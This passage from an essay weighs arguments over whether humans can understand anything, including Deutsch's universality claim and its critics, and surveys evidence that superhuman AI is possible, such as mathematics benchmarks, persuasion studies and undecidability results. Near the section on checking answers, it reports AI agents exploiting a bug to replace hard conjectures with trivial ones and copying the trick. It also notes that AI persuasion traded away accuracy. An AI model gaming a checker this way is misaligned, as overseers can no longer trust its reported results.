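The astronomer Martin Rees makes a more cautious claim. In his essay *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*, Rees (2014) argues against the idea in the title. He writes that the human intellect "may hit the buffers", though he expects most sciences to go much further first. Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?* quotes his worry that we may be unaware of concepts crucial to understanding physical reality, as monkeys are unaware of Darwinism.

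In his book, Deutsch answers that if the extra capacity Rees has in mind is only speed and memory, computers can supply it. If it is anything else, Deutsch says, Rees is claiming that the world can't be explained, and might as well believe in the supernatural. The second part of this answer overlooks the possibility that something has a natural explanation humans can't understand. Quantum theory is a natural explanation that chimpanzees can't understand, and McGinn believes humans are in the same position with consciousness.

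Deutsch's better reply to Patel was that anyone who calls something impossible has to explain why, since otherwise people could make the same claim about anything. Nobody could immediately disprove that a robot had just replaced Patel and would recite a prepared script for the next few minutes, but that is no reason to believe it. Mathematicians have proved that certain questions are undecidable, but Rees offers only an analogy with monkeys.

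That is a good reason not to believe that any particular subject is closed to us, but it isn't a reason to believe that every subject is open. Deutsch's own claim also needs an explanation, and he accepts that no experiment could prove it wrong.

### Walls, swamps and four-dimensional cubes

McGinn does try to explain the limit, and Boudry and colleagues raise two objections. One is that to know humans can never understand consciousness, McGinn would have to know what consciousness is like, how the human mind works and why the two don't fit. His own theory says we can't know that much about consciousness.

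They also think McGinn confuses being unable to form a correct theory with having a correct theory that nobody can picture or find intuitive. A tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, shows the difference. A square has 4 corners and a cube has 8, because each new dimension doubles the number, so a tesseract has 16. Four edges meet at each corner and each edge joins two corners, so it has 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. Anyone can follow this, though probably nobody can picture a tesseract as they can a cube. Similarly, physicists use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions but find it very hard to make sense of. McGinn's evidence is largely that we are bewildered when we think about consciousness, but theories we already have bewilder us too.

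Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors see that human brains evolved for slow movement, weak gravity and medium-sized objects, and conclude that the species will never understand curved space-time or quantum theory. Our brains have hardly changed since, but people came to understand both by inventing mathematics and instruments and by sharing the work among many minds.

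If human inquiry does have a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect it to be more like a swamp than a wall. Progress would take more and more effort without ever becoming impossible. This view is more hopeful than McGinn's, but a mind whose progress slowed less than ours could still get much further before running out of time or resources.

### Apes with human minds

Steps 1 and 2 of Deutsch's argument can't explain what is special about humans, because Turing completeness is so easy to achieve. Nobody thinks a row of black and white squares understands anything, but Matthew Cook proved that a long enough row is Turing-complete if its squares change colour by a suitable rule. The same fixed rule applies to every square and depends only on the colours of that square and its two neighbours.

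Deutsch agrees that hardware isn't what separates us from other animals. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a complete human intellect, though installing one would require intricate changes to its neurons and would be highly immoral. Yampolskiy (2017) similarly suggests in *The Singularity May Be Near* that a dog might learn to play a decent game of chess with thousands of years of training, because its brain is a network of neurons much like ours. He stresses that this is speculation until someone tries it on an accurate simulation of a dog.

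These examples weaken the argument that humans could understand anything with enough extra hardware. With unlimited added hardware and rewiring, even an ape could understand quantum theory, though no actual ape can. Saying that a mind could understand something after suitable changes is therefore a much weaker claim than saying it can understand it now. The weaker claim is almost empty if the changes are large enough, since engineers could replace a human brain piece by piece with something far more intelligent. The resulting mind would understand more than we do, but it would be odd to count that as a human achievement.

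So the argument depends on step 3. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay by a supporter, says that human universality "falls out of" the Church–Turing thesis, the principle that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by following rules. But following rules is different from inventing an explanation, so the thesis can't establish that there is no limit to the explanations humans can invent.

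The comparison with numbers also has a weakness. Ten digits can express every whole number, but they can't express a third or the square root of two without further notation. So a system can be universal for one domain without covering a larger one. Similarly, humans may be able to create every explanation of a certain type, but there may be other types. Nobody can name an explanation of another type, but we wouldn't expect to be able to name one we couldn't understand.

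### A calculation that takes 95 lifetimes

Strictly speaking, no brain is Turing-complete, because that requires unlimited memory. Every other physical mind has the same limit, so this doesn't by itself make any of them more capable than ours. But it means that speed and memory determine what a mind can do in the real universe.

Deutsch's own field, quantum computing, provides an extreme example. An ordinary computer can imitate a quantum computer, given unlimited time and memory. The most direct method is to keep track of 2ⁿ numbers for a quantum computer with *n* quantum bits. For 300 quantum bits, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. So although both machines can compute the same things in principle, they are vastly unequal in practice.

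The human brain is also very slow at running programs. Someone carrying out a program by hand, at one elementary step a second for 16 hours a day, would complete about 1.05 billion steps in 50 years. A calculation of 100 billion steps would take about 95 times as long. A language model with 50 billion parameters (the numbers its developers adjust during training) does roughly that much arithmetic to produce one short piece of text, often a single word. At full speed, one H100 chip could do that arithmetic in a ten-thousandth of a second.

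If 95 people passed the work down the generations and the last of them wrote down the correct word, none of them would need to know what the calculation was for. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with a thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Some philosophers reply that the man and the book together understand Chinese, but even if they are right, the man himself does not.

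Deutsch points out that we can also understand something without being able to calculate it. If a law of physics contained an undecidable function, we could call it *f*(*x*) and study its properties. We would sometimes be unable to predict what happens, but we could still understand the law.

Deutsch would give the 100 billion steps to a computer. Using a computer this way sometimes extends human understanding. No scientist could model the climate in their head, as Boudry and colleagues note, but scientists with computer models understand global warming well. They know which equations are in the model and can change one part to see what happens.

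However, this works only if people can divide the explanation into pieces small enough to think about and then see how the pieces fit together. The computer proof that draughts is a draw may be an example where they can't. Anyone could check a few of its positions, but nobody has a short explanation of why neither side can force a win. Deutsch could say there is nothing more to understand. Or we may lack the memory to notice a pattern in those positions, like the learner who had room for only three items and missed the repetition.

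### Which humans are universal?

If universality is all or nothing, a person either has it or doesn't. Patel asked Deutsch whether a "village idiot" could create the theory of quantum computing if he wanted to. Patel cited a survey in which 21% to 24% of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy. He said people at that level can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip.

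Deutsch said that severe brain damage can make such tasks impossible, but that if so many people struggle with them, the cause must be software. By software he means the brain's programs, including what people have learned and want to learn. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to study, though nothing is wrong with his brain. When some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate to a very alien place, they soon spoke languages they had never wanted to learn.

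The literacy figures are weaker evidence than Patel suggests. *Adult Literacy in America*, the survey's 1993 report, says that many adults at the lowest level could add up a deposit slip. A quarter of the group were immigrants, who may still have been learning English.

Patel's other evidence is harder to dismiss. He says the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, roughly the same as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggests that parents may unknowingly respond to some trait the twins share, perhaps an aspect of their appearance, and that this affects their scores. But nobody has identified such a trait, and its effect would have to be very large. Studies of separated twins are small, and adoption agencies tend to choose similar homes, so the true genetic effect may be smaller than 0.8 implies, though it is unlikely to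 be zero.

In an online debate about whether anything could be far more intelligent than humans, one participant asked whether a person with an IQ of 70 is universal, then asked about 80 and 90. If universality begins at some score, those who think humans are universal have to explain what changes there. If it increases gradually, humans may have only part of it, and another mind could have more.

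Deutsch avoids this problem by treating everyone without a serious brain defect as universal. But then the inventors of quantum computing and people who will never follow a lecture on it both count as universal. If two universal humans can differ that much in what they understand, a universal machine could exceed the inventors by at least as much.

### Are humans fully general?

Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, denies that humans are universal. He calls an agent general only if it can learn anything another agent can learn, so a single task that some machine can learn and no human can would be enough to show that humans are not general. The child with the randomly reconnected optic nerve is one of his examples. Others are tasks computer programs already do, such as working out a password from the sound of typing, or telling from a photograph of someone's retina whether they smoke.

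It is hard to prove that nobody could ever learn a task, so Yampolskiy suggests estimating how fast people can process the necessary information and checking whether 120 years, a very generous human lifespan, would be long enough. At 10 bits a second, a skill that requires more than about 4.7 gigabytes of information would take longer than that to learn, at least for a person learning it deliberately and without a computer.

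Yampolskiy's examples count against the idea that humans can perform every mental task, but Deutsch's claim is about explanations. People may never see the signs of smoking in a retina, yet they can understand how a program learns to detect them and investigate which signs it uses. The program doesn't explain anything. The examples are also about people without computers, while Deutsch allows people any tool they can build.

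Yampolskiy also says that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. This follows from his definition of AGI as a system that can learn everything learnable, and it does not show whether anyone could build such a system.

He makes a better point against the argument from history when he quotes LeCun's remark that we think we are general because we can't imagine tasks outside our comprehension. The extraterrestrial anthropologists were wrong about curved space-time, but we know about that case because humans eventually understood it. If there were facts that humans could never understand, we couldn't list them to weigh against our successes. Past progress is still evidence that we can understand much more than evolution prepared us to, but it can't establish that we can understand everything.

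### If Deutsch is right

If Deutsch is right about universality, there is a physical limit to the range of things a mind can understand, and humans, like any other universal mind, have already reached it. But his argument doesn't show that humans are also at the limit of how fast a mind can think, how much it can think about at once, or how reliably it gets things right.

The person who started the online debate believed, much like Deutsch, that once a mind becomes universal, "there's nowhere higher to jump to". Several people who replied accepted this, or supposed it for the sake of argument, and still expected a machine to be vastly more capable. One pointed out that every human expert knows almost nothing about most subjects. A single mind that had mastered chemistry, law, engineering and everything else could notice connections that no team of specialists would, because no specialist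 would have both halves of the idea.

Another mentioned reliability, where a difference in degree can have very large effects. Suppose a planner gets each step wrong 5% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the plan. It has an even chance of completing only 13 or 14 steps. If its error rate falls to one in 100 million, it has an even chance of completing about 69 million. The better planner can carry out plans that the other would almost never finish, even if it has no concept that the other lacks.

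The person who started the debate came to agree that thinking about many things at once might make a machine hugely more capable, perhaps able to solve in a reasonable time problems that would take human mathematicians and scientists centuries. They still doubted that it could solve anything humans would *never* solve, and they regarded that kind of gap as the real difference between us and chimpanzees.

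Some participants thought this remaining disagreement had little practical importance, because being able to understand a machine's plan in 300 years wouldn't help anyone trying to stop it. Deutsch answers that people could use the same technology to think just as fast, but Patel doubts that anyone could expand the speed and memory of a human brain so easily. Until somebody can, some explanations may take longer than a lifetime to understand, even if any human could understand them given enough time.

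## What would show that superhuman general intelligence is possible?

Even if humans could understand anything given enough time, a machine could still be more capable than the best of us in nearly every domain. People offer several kinds of evidence that such a machine is possible, some much stronger than others. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
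|---|---|---|
| No known law of nature forbids it | Nobody has a proof that it is impossible | Whether there is an obstacle nobody has discovered |
| Someone describes how to build it from parts that already work | It is possible if the parts work together | Whether they do |
| Machines beat the best humans in single domains | Humans are not at the ceiling in those domains | Whether one system could do the same everywhere |
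| One system beats the best humans across nearly all domains | It is possible, and people can build it | How much further intelligence could go |

Only the last row describes an *existence proof*, which shows that something is possible by producing a case of it. How hard one is to produce depends on which humans the machine has to beat. Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years. They would place a machine that only matches human experts at everything between AGI and ASI. They also consider a stricter definition, on which a machine is an ASI only if it does just as well alone as with a large group of people helping. They keep the easier definition, partly because people would still have to direct even a machine that met the stricter one towards results they find worthwhile.

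### No known law forbids it

Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that no machine can break the laws of physics or compute anything that a Turing machine couldn't compute with enough time. Brains face the same limits, so neither gives humans an advantage. Fox sees no deeper reason why a machine could not have general intelligence, and he argues that if it can, it can also exceed us. Someone who denies this has to believe that for every ability machines take over, such as chess, people keep another, such as perception, so that the two stay balanced overall. That gets harder to believe as machines overtake people at more things.

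An obstacle can exist before anyone discovers it, which weakens this kind of argument. Perpetual motion machines were impossible in 1775, though no accepted law yet ruled them out. The French Academy of Sciences stopped considering designs for them that year, but physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s.

### Can people keep improving the method?

Chalmers gives a more specific reason to expect that human-level machines will lead to superhuman ones. He calls a method of creating intelligent systems *extendible* if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. He argues that people will create human-level AI by an extendible method, that they will then be able to extend the method, and that extending it will produce something more intelligent than any human. The last two claims follow almost immediately from the definition, so the argument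 depends on whether the method that produces human-level AI is extendible.

Chalmers rules out biological reproduction and brain emulation (simulating a particular brain on a computer) as methods that can be extended to produce greater intelligence, according to a New Atlantis report on one of his talks. Making the simulation more accurate only makes it more like the person whose brain it copies. Writing a program looks more promising because, according to LessWrong's *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence*, all known software seems improvable.

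Some software can be improved only up to a point. A programmer can keep improving a noughts-and-crosses program until it never loses, and then its play can't get any better. Someone who thinks human intelligence is the maximum will expect AI to reach a similar limit, and Chalmers's definition doesn't rule this out. But his argument does show that their view requires a big coincidence, because the method would have to keep working up to the level of the best humans and then stop.

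### A human mind run faster

The simplest construction, which Aaronson imagined for Einstein, is a simulated human brain that runs a thousand times faster than the original, with no improvement in its intelligence.

The construction assumes that a computer can reproduce everything in a brain that matters for thinking, that people can measure a brain in enough detail, and that they can afford the hardware. Measuring a human brain in that detail is a long way off. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has over 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also doesn't show how each neuron behaves.

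The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci objected, in a piece on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that speed alone doesn't make a machine intelligent. That doesn't count against this construction, because the simulated person would be intelligent before anyone sped them up.

A more serious limit is that thinking is only part of most projects. Suppose a fraction *f* of a project's time goes on experiments that nobody can hurry, and the rest is thinking. A mind that thinks *s* times faster finishes

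1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

times sooner. If a tenth of the project is experiments and the mind is 1,000 times faster, that is 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9.

| Share of the project that nobody can hurry | How much sooner a mind 1,000 times faster finishes | The most that any speed could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 times | No limit |
| 1% | 91 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 9.9 times | 10 times |
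| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |

If a ten-year project includes one year of experiments, a system that thinks a thousand times faster than humans would still need a year and about three days to finish it. Thinking a million times faster would save only those three days. Genewein and colleagues give chemical reactions, the study of living organisms and the manufacture of better chips as examples of work that takes time however fast a system thinks.

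Their ASI should also finish in at most a tenth of the time the experts need. On this project, a faster mind could not quite do that unless it needed fewer experiments. It might well need fewer, because it would have more time to plan each one and could simulate some instead. We would expect extra speed to help most in pure mathematics, where there is usually nothing to wait for.

### Many copies of one mind

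Copying needs only one program that thinks about as well as a capable person, and enough computers to run it many times. Nobody would have to train the copies. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. A company with an artificial researcher could probably increase the number of copies it runs about 20-fold within hours by taking its computers off other work.

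The construction also assumes that a group of copies can do much more than one copy, which isn't always true. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move in an online game. Extra copies also add little to a job in which each step depends on the one before.

Copies may also make the same mistakes. Suppose each member of a group is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question. The majority of 101 people judging independently will be right about 98% of the time, but 101 copies that always agree with one another will be right only 60% of the time, the same as a single copy. Real copies would fall in between, since people could give them different instructions or evidence. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much nearly identical AI models gain from working together.

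### Every expert's skills in one system

Another construction combines the skills of every human expert in one system. We know each skill is possible because somebody has it, but we have to assume that one system can hold them all without the skills interfering with each other.

Life is too short for anyone to master more than a few fields. If each field takes ten years to master, a person can master five in a 50-year career and connect ten pairs of fields. A system that had mastered 100 fields could connect 4,950 pairs. Even if it only equaled the best human within each field, it would be better than any individual at problems that need several fields at once. Its advantage over a committee of 100 experts would be smaller, because the committee also covers every pair, though its members have to explain things to one another.

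Genewein and colleagues describe a possible obstacle called the *abstraction barrier*: AI systems that learn from human writing may be able to recombine human concepts but unable to invent new ones. They imagine training a modern language model on as much data as today, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as calculus and electromagnetism. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar test, in which an AI gets the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and has to come up with general relativity.

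Hassabis's test is the fairer of the two, because no human went from pre-Newtonian science to relativity alone. That took many people and more than 200 years after Newton's main work, so a model's failure to do it in one go would not show that it was below the human level.

### What machines have done in mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to look for superhuman ability because there are no experiments to wait for and other people can check the answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests AI models on a set of very hard problems called FrontierMath. When its hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 in September 2026. It then solved the last remaining problem that no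 AI had solved.

Probably no single mathematician could do as well, because the problems come from so many specialised areas. But someone had to know the answers to mark them, so even a perfect score can't show that a machine has surpassed what mathematicians collectively know. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes moving to problems nobody has solved, once AI could solve those meant only for top experts.

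Many of the best-known unsolved problems in mathematics come from Paul Erdős. People were already using them informally to judge AI, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). An informal test lets a company announce its successes and keep quiet about its failures, so *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) fixed the problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. The AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each problem, with a $300 budget and a 72-hour limit.

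Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI models, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, solving two of 68 problems. Human mathematicians had left all 68 unsolved, and few would expect to settle even one in three days, so the score is better than it sounds next to 97.6%. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 had been solved, according to Epoch AI (2026). That count includes any solutions that people found without AI or that cost more than the budget, so we can't credit all 17 to machines.

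AI had already produced some important results before this test. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) highlights one on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and calls such results an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told the magazine that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

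Genewein and colleagues list more recent claims, including a proof about the equations of fluid motion and hundreds of manuscripts that an AI wrote in a single batch. Some of these are only candidate results, including one that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about which problems no computer can solve quickly.

If the main results hold up, machines can prove some theorems that the best mathematicians tried and failed to prove. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and build theories that others use for decades, and a list of solved problems is little evidence of whether machines can do these things.

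### Persuasion, research and unfamiliar tasks

AI has also beaten leading humans at persuasion, a domain with no formal proofs. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. An earlier study led by Kobi Hackenburg, from 2025, found that AI was most persuasive when it packed its messages with factual claims, though this made many of the claims less accurate. People can't produce claims nearly as fast, so part of AI's lead may come from speed.

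AI agents have done less well at research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got a similar result on one of the papers. Two cases are too few to establish a limit, newer models now exist, and people may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. Even so, a machine better than the best humans at research should have persuaded at least one set of authors.

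ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its choices. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model retains.

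The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models. For an existence proof, it seems fair to count the model and the harness as one system, just as we let a person use a notebook, as long as nobody built the answers into the harness. But even a score of 99.9% on this test shows only that a machine can do what people already can.

Tests of computer use have a different problem. OSWorld, which Tianbao Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024, asks an AI to do ordinary jobs such as editing a spreadsheet. The human score is about 72%, but it comes from students who had not used the programs before. A machine could beat that score and still be much worse than someone who works with spreadsheets every day.

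These studies compare machines with people, often ordinary people, in one domain at a time. None of them shows a single system outperforming the best humans in nearly all domains.

### Are these systems general at all?

People also disagree about whether current AI has general intelligence. In a commentary in *Nature* in early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that it does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their case and prints replies from readers, many of them philosophers. Chen and his colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They think we should judge machines the way we judge other people, by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. By that standard, they say, language models have already given us more evidence of general intelligence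 than we ask of any individual person.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied that good answers don't prove intelligence. A large enough look-up table could contain a suitable reply to anything that anyone might type, but nobody would call it intelligent. The table would be impossibly large, because 26 letters and a space allow about 10¹⁴³ possible messages of 100 characters, and the observable universe has only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts this, but says behaviour is still only part of the evidence. We also know that other people have brains like ours and that engineers built language models to produce text like ours.

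Another critic, Will Conner, finds it plausible that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in new situations. Chen and his colleagues answer that something could be intelligent even if it only spoke when asked, like the oracle at Delphi. Since then, AI agents have shown limited initiative in choosing how to pursue goals set by people. Genewein and colleagues describe groups of agents that coordinated when the usual approaches failed, and found methods their testers had not anticipated.

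Elisa Freschi objects that a child learns a language from far fewer examples than a language model needs. Chen and his colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is just as good as one who reached it in a year. This is a fair reply about skills already learned, but general intelligence includes the ability to learn, and a slow learner is at a disadvantage when there are only a few examples.

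Their claim remains contested among AI researchers too. Genewein and colleagues report relatively broad agreement that even human-level AGI will require additions to the current approach, such as the ability to keep learning after training.

Much of this dispute does not affect the existence proof. If a machine beat the best humans at nearly everything, including problems that were new to it, humans would not be the maximum, even if Maudlin were right that the machine was not really intelligent in the way we are. The dispute matters more before that happens, when people have to guess from a few dozen tests how a system will do on the next one. How the system gets its answers is then very relevant, because a look-up table fails on any question that isn't in it.

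### Tests that run out

It is hard to prove that a machine has met a standard that people keep changing. Chess was a popular test of thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, after which it seemed less important, as Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts. Some of these changes are reasonable, since Deep Blue could only play chess, but they make it hard to know when the argument is over. In 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, but it isn't clear how the panel would decide.

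Even a fixed test stops being useful once machines get everything right. Suppose a machine solves all 43 problems in a set that fairly represents some field. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 7%, because a machine that failed that often would solve all 43 about one time in 23. Another machine with the same perfect score might be far better. Mistakes in the problems add to the uncertainty. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

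Chess programs can still be compared after they have beaten every human, because they can play one another. Genewein and colleagues suggest looking for similar contests in other domains, or giving machines open-ended goals such as scientific progress, although these produce results slowly. They think nobody yet knows how to measure *general* ability above the human level. Comparing a machine directly with tens of thousands of experts over ten years would be impractical, and people who gave a superintelligence only mundane tasks might not notice that it was superintelligent.

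### Checking answers that people could not produce

People can often check an answer they could not have found. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He said finding these numbers had taken him "three years of Sundays", but anyone can confirm the result by multiplying them. In the same way, people can recognise that a machine has done something they could not do, as long as the result is easier to check than to find.

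Formal proofs make it much easier to check an AI's results in mathematics. When OpenAI announced ten results by GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, it supplied a Lean proof for each. Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, so nobody has to trust the AI. But SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. If the formal statement didn't require the two numbers to be prime, Lean would accept a proof of a trivial fact.

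An answer can also be correct without being new. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, replied that the model had found solutions in published papers he hadn't known about, and Weil withdrew the claim.

Machines may even learn to fool the checker. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott.

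Most domains have nothing like Lean. If a machine recommends an economic policy that no expert would have chosen, people can't verify it line by line, so they have to try it and wait for the results. They may still be unsure afterwards, because they can't see what another policy would have done.

### Is superintelligence undecidable?

A deeper problem might arise if no procedure could recognise superintelligence even in principle. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued for something close to this in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). They relied on Rice's theorem, which states that if some programs' answers have a property and others' don't, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its answers have that property. They concluded that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent.

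Fox thinks this is a mistake. Rice's theorem applies only to properties that depend entirely on a program's answers, and he argues that intelligence also depends on how quickly the program gives them. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have thought it less intelligent, even with the same answers. If Fox is right, Rice's theorem does not apply to intelligence, and whether a procedure could recognise every intelligent machine remains open. His paper is therefore a criticism of an earlier attempt to prove that superintelligence is undecidable, not a proof of it.

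His reply doesn't rule out other proofs, and one is easy to construct if a superintelligence must do well on tasks of every length. A superintelligent program could be given one extra rule. When it gets a task that is *n* symbols long, it first runs a second program for *n* steps, and if that program has finished, it gives a useless answer. The modified program is then superintelligent only if the second program never finishes. We could therefore use a procedure that always recognised superintelligence to determine whether any given program will ever finish, which Turing proved impossible.

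Neither this argument nor Alfonseca's rules out an existence proof. Both concern procedures that have to work for every possible program, while an existence proof needs only one machine that people have examined closely. Similarly, anyone can see that a program that prints one word and stops will finish, even though no procedure can determine whether every program will. People also care about tasks of limited length that a machine has to do in a reasonable time, and they can observe how well it does them.

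### What would count against it

The strongest evidence against superhuman general intelligence would be a proof that the best human methods are already as good as possible in most domains. The proof would have to cover science and engineering as thoroughly as the computer proof covered draughts, and nobody has anything like it.

Experiments could also count against the possibility of superhuman general intelligence. Suppose developers kept adding computing power and tried several very different designs, and the systems learned from simulations and experiments as well as from human writing. If they all stopped improving at about the level of the best humans in most domains, a ceiling there would be a good explanation. If only systems trained on human writing alone stopped there, a shortage of data could explain it instead. It would also count against the possibility if every gain in one domain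 caused an equal loss in another, however large the system.

By comparison, the fact that nobody has built a superhuman general intelligence yet is weak evidence that it can't be done. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely people were to have succeeded by now if it were possible. Suppose someone starts out 80% confident that people can build one. If they thought success by now had a 10% chance in that case, the failure should lower their confidence only to 78%. If they thought it had a 90% chance, their confidence should fall to 29%.

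Failure was good evidence against perpetual motion because inventors had tried hundreds of designs over centuries, and one small working machine would have been enough to show it was possible. But AI systems that can attempt tasks in almost any domain have existed for only a few years, and they are still improving quickly. Even a century of failure to build superhuman general intelligence would mostly be evidence about the practical ceiling, since a civilisation with better methods or far more energy might still succeed.
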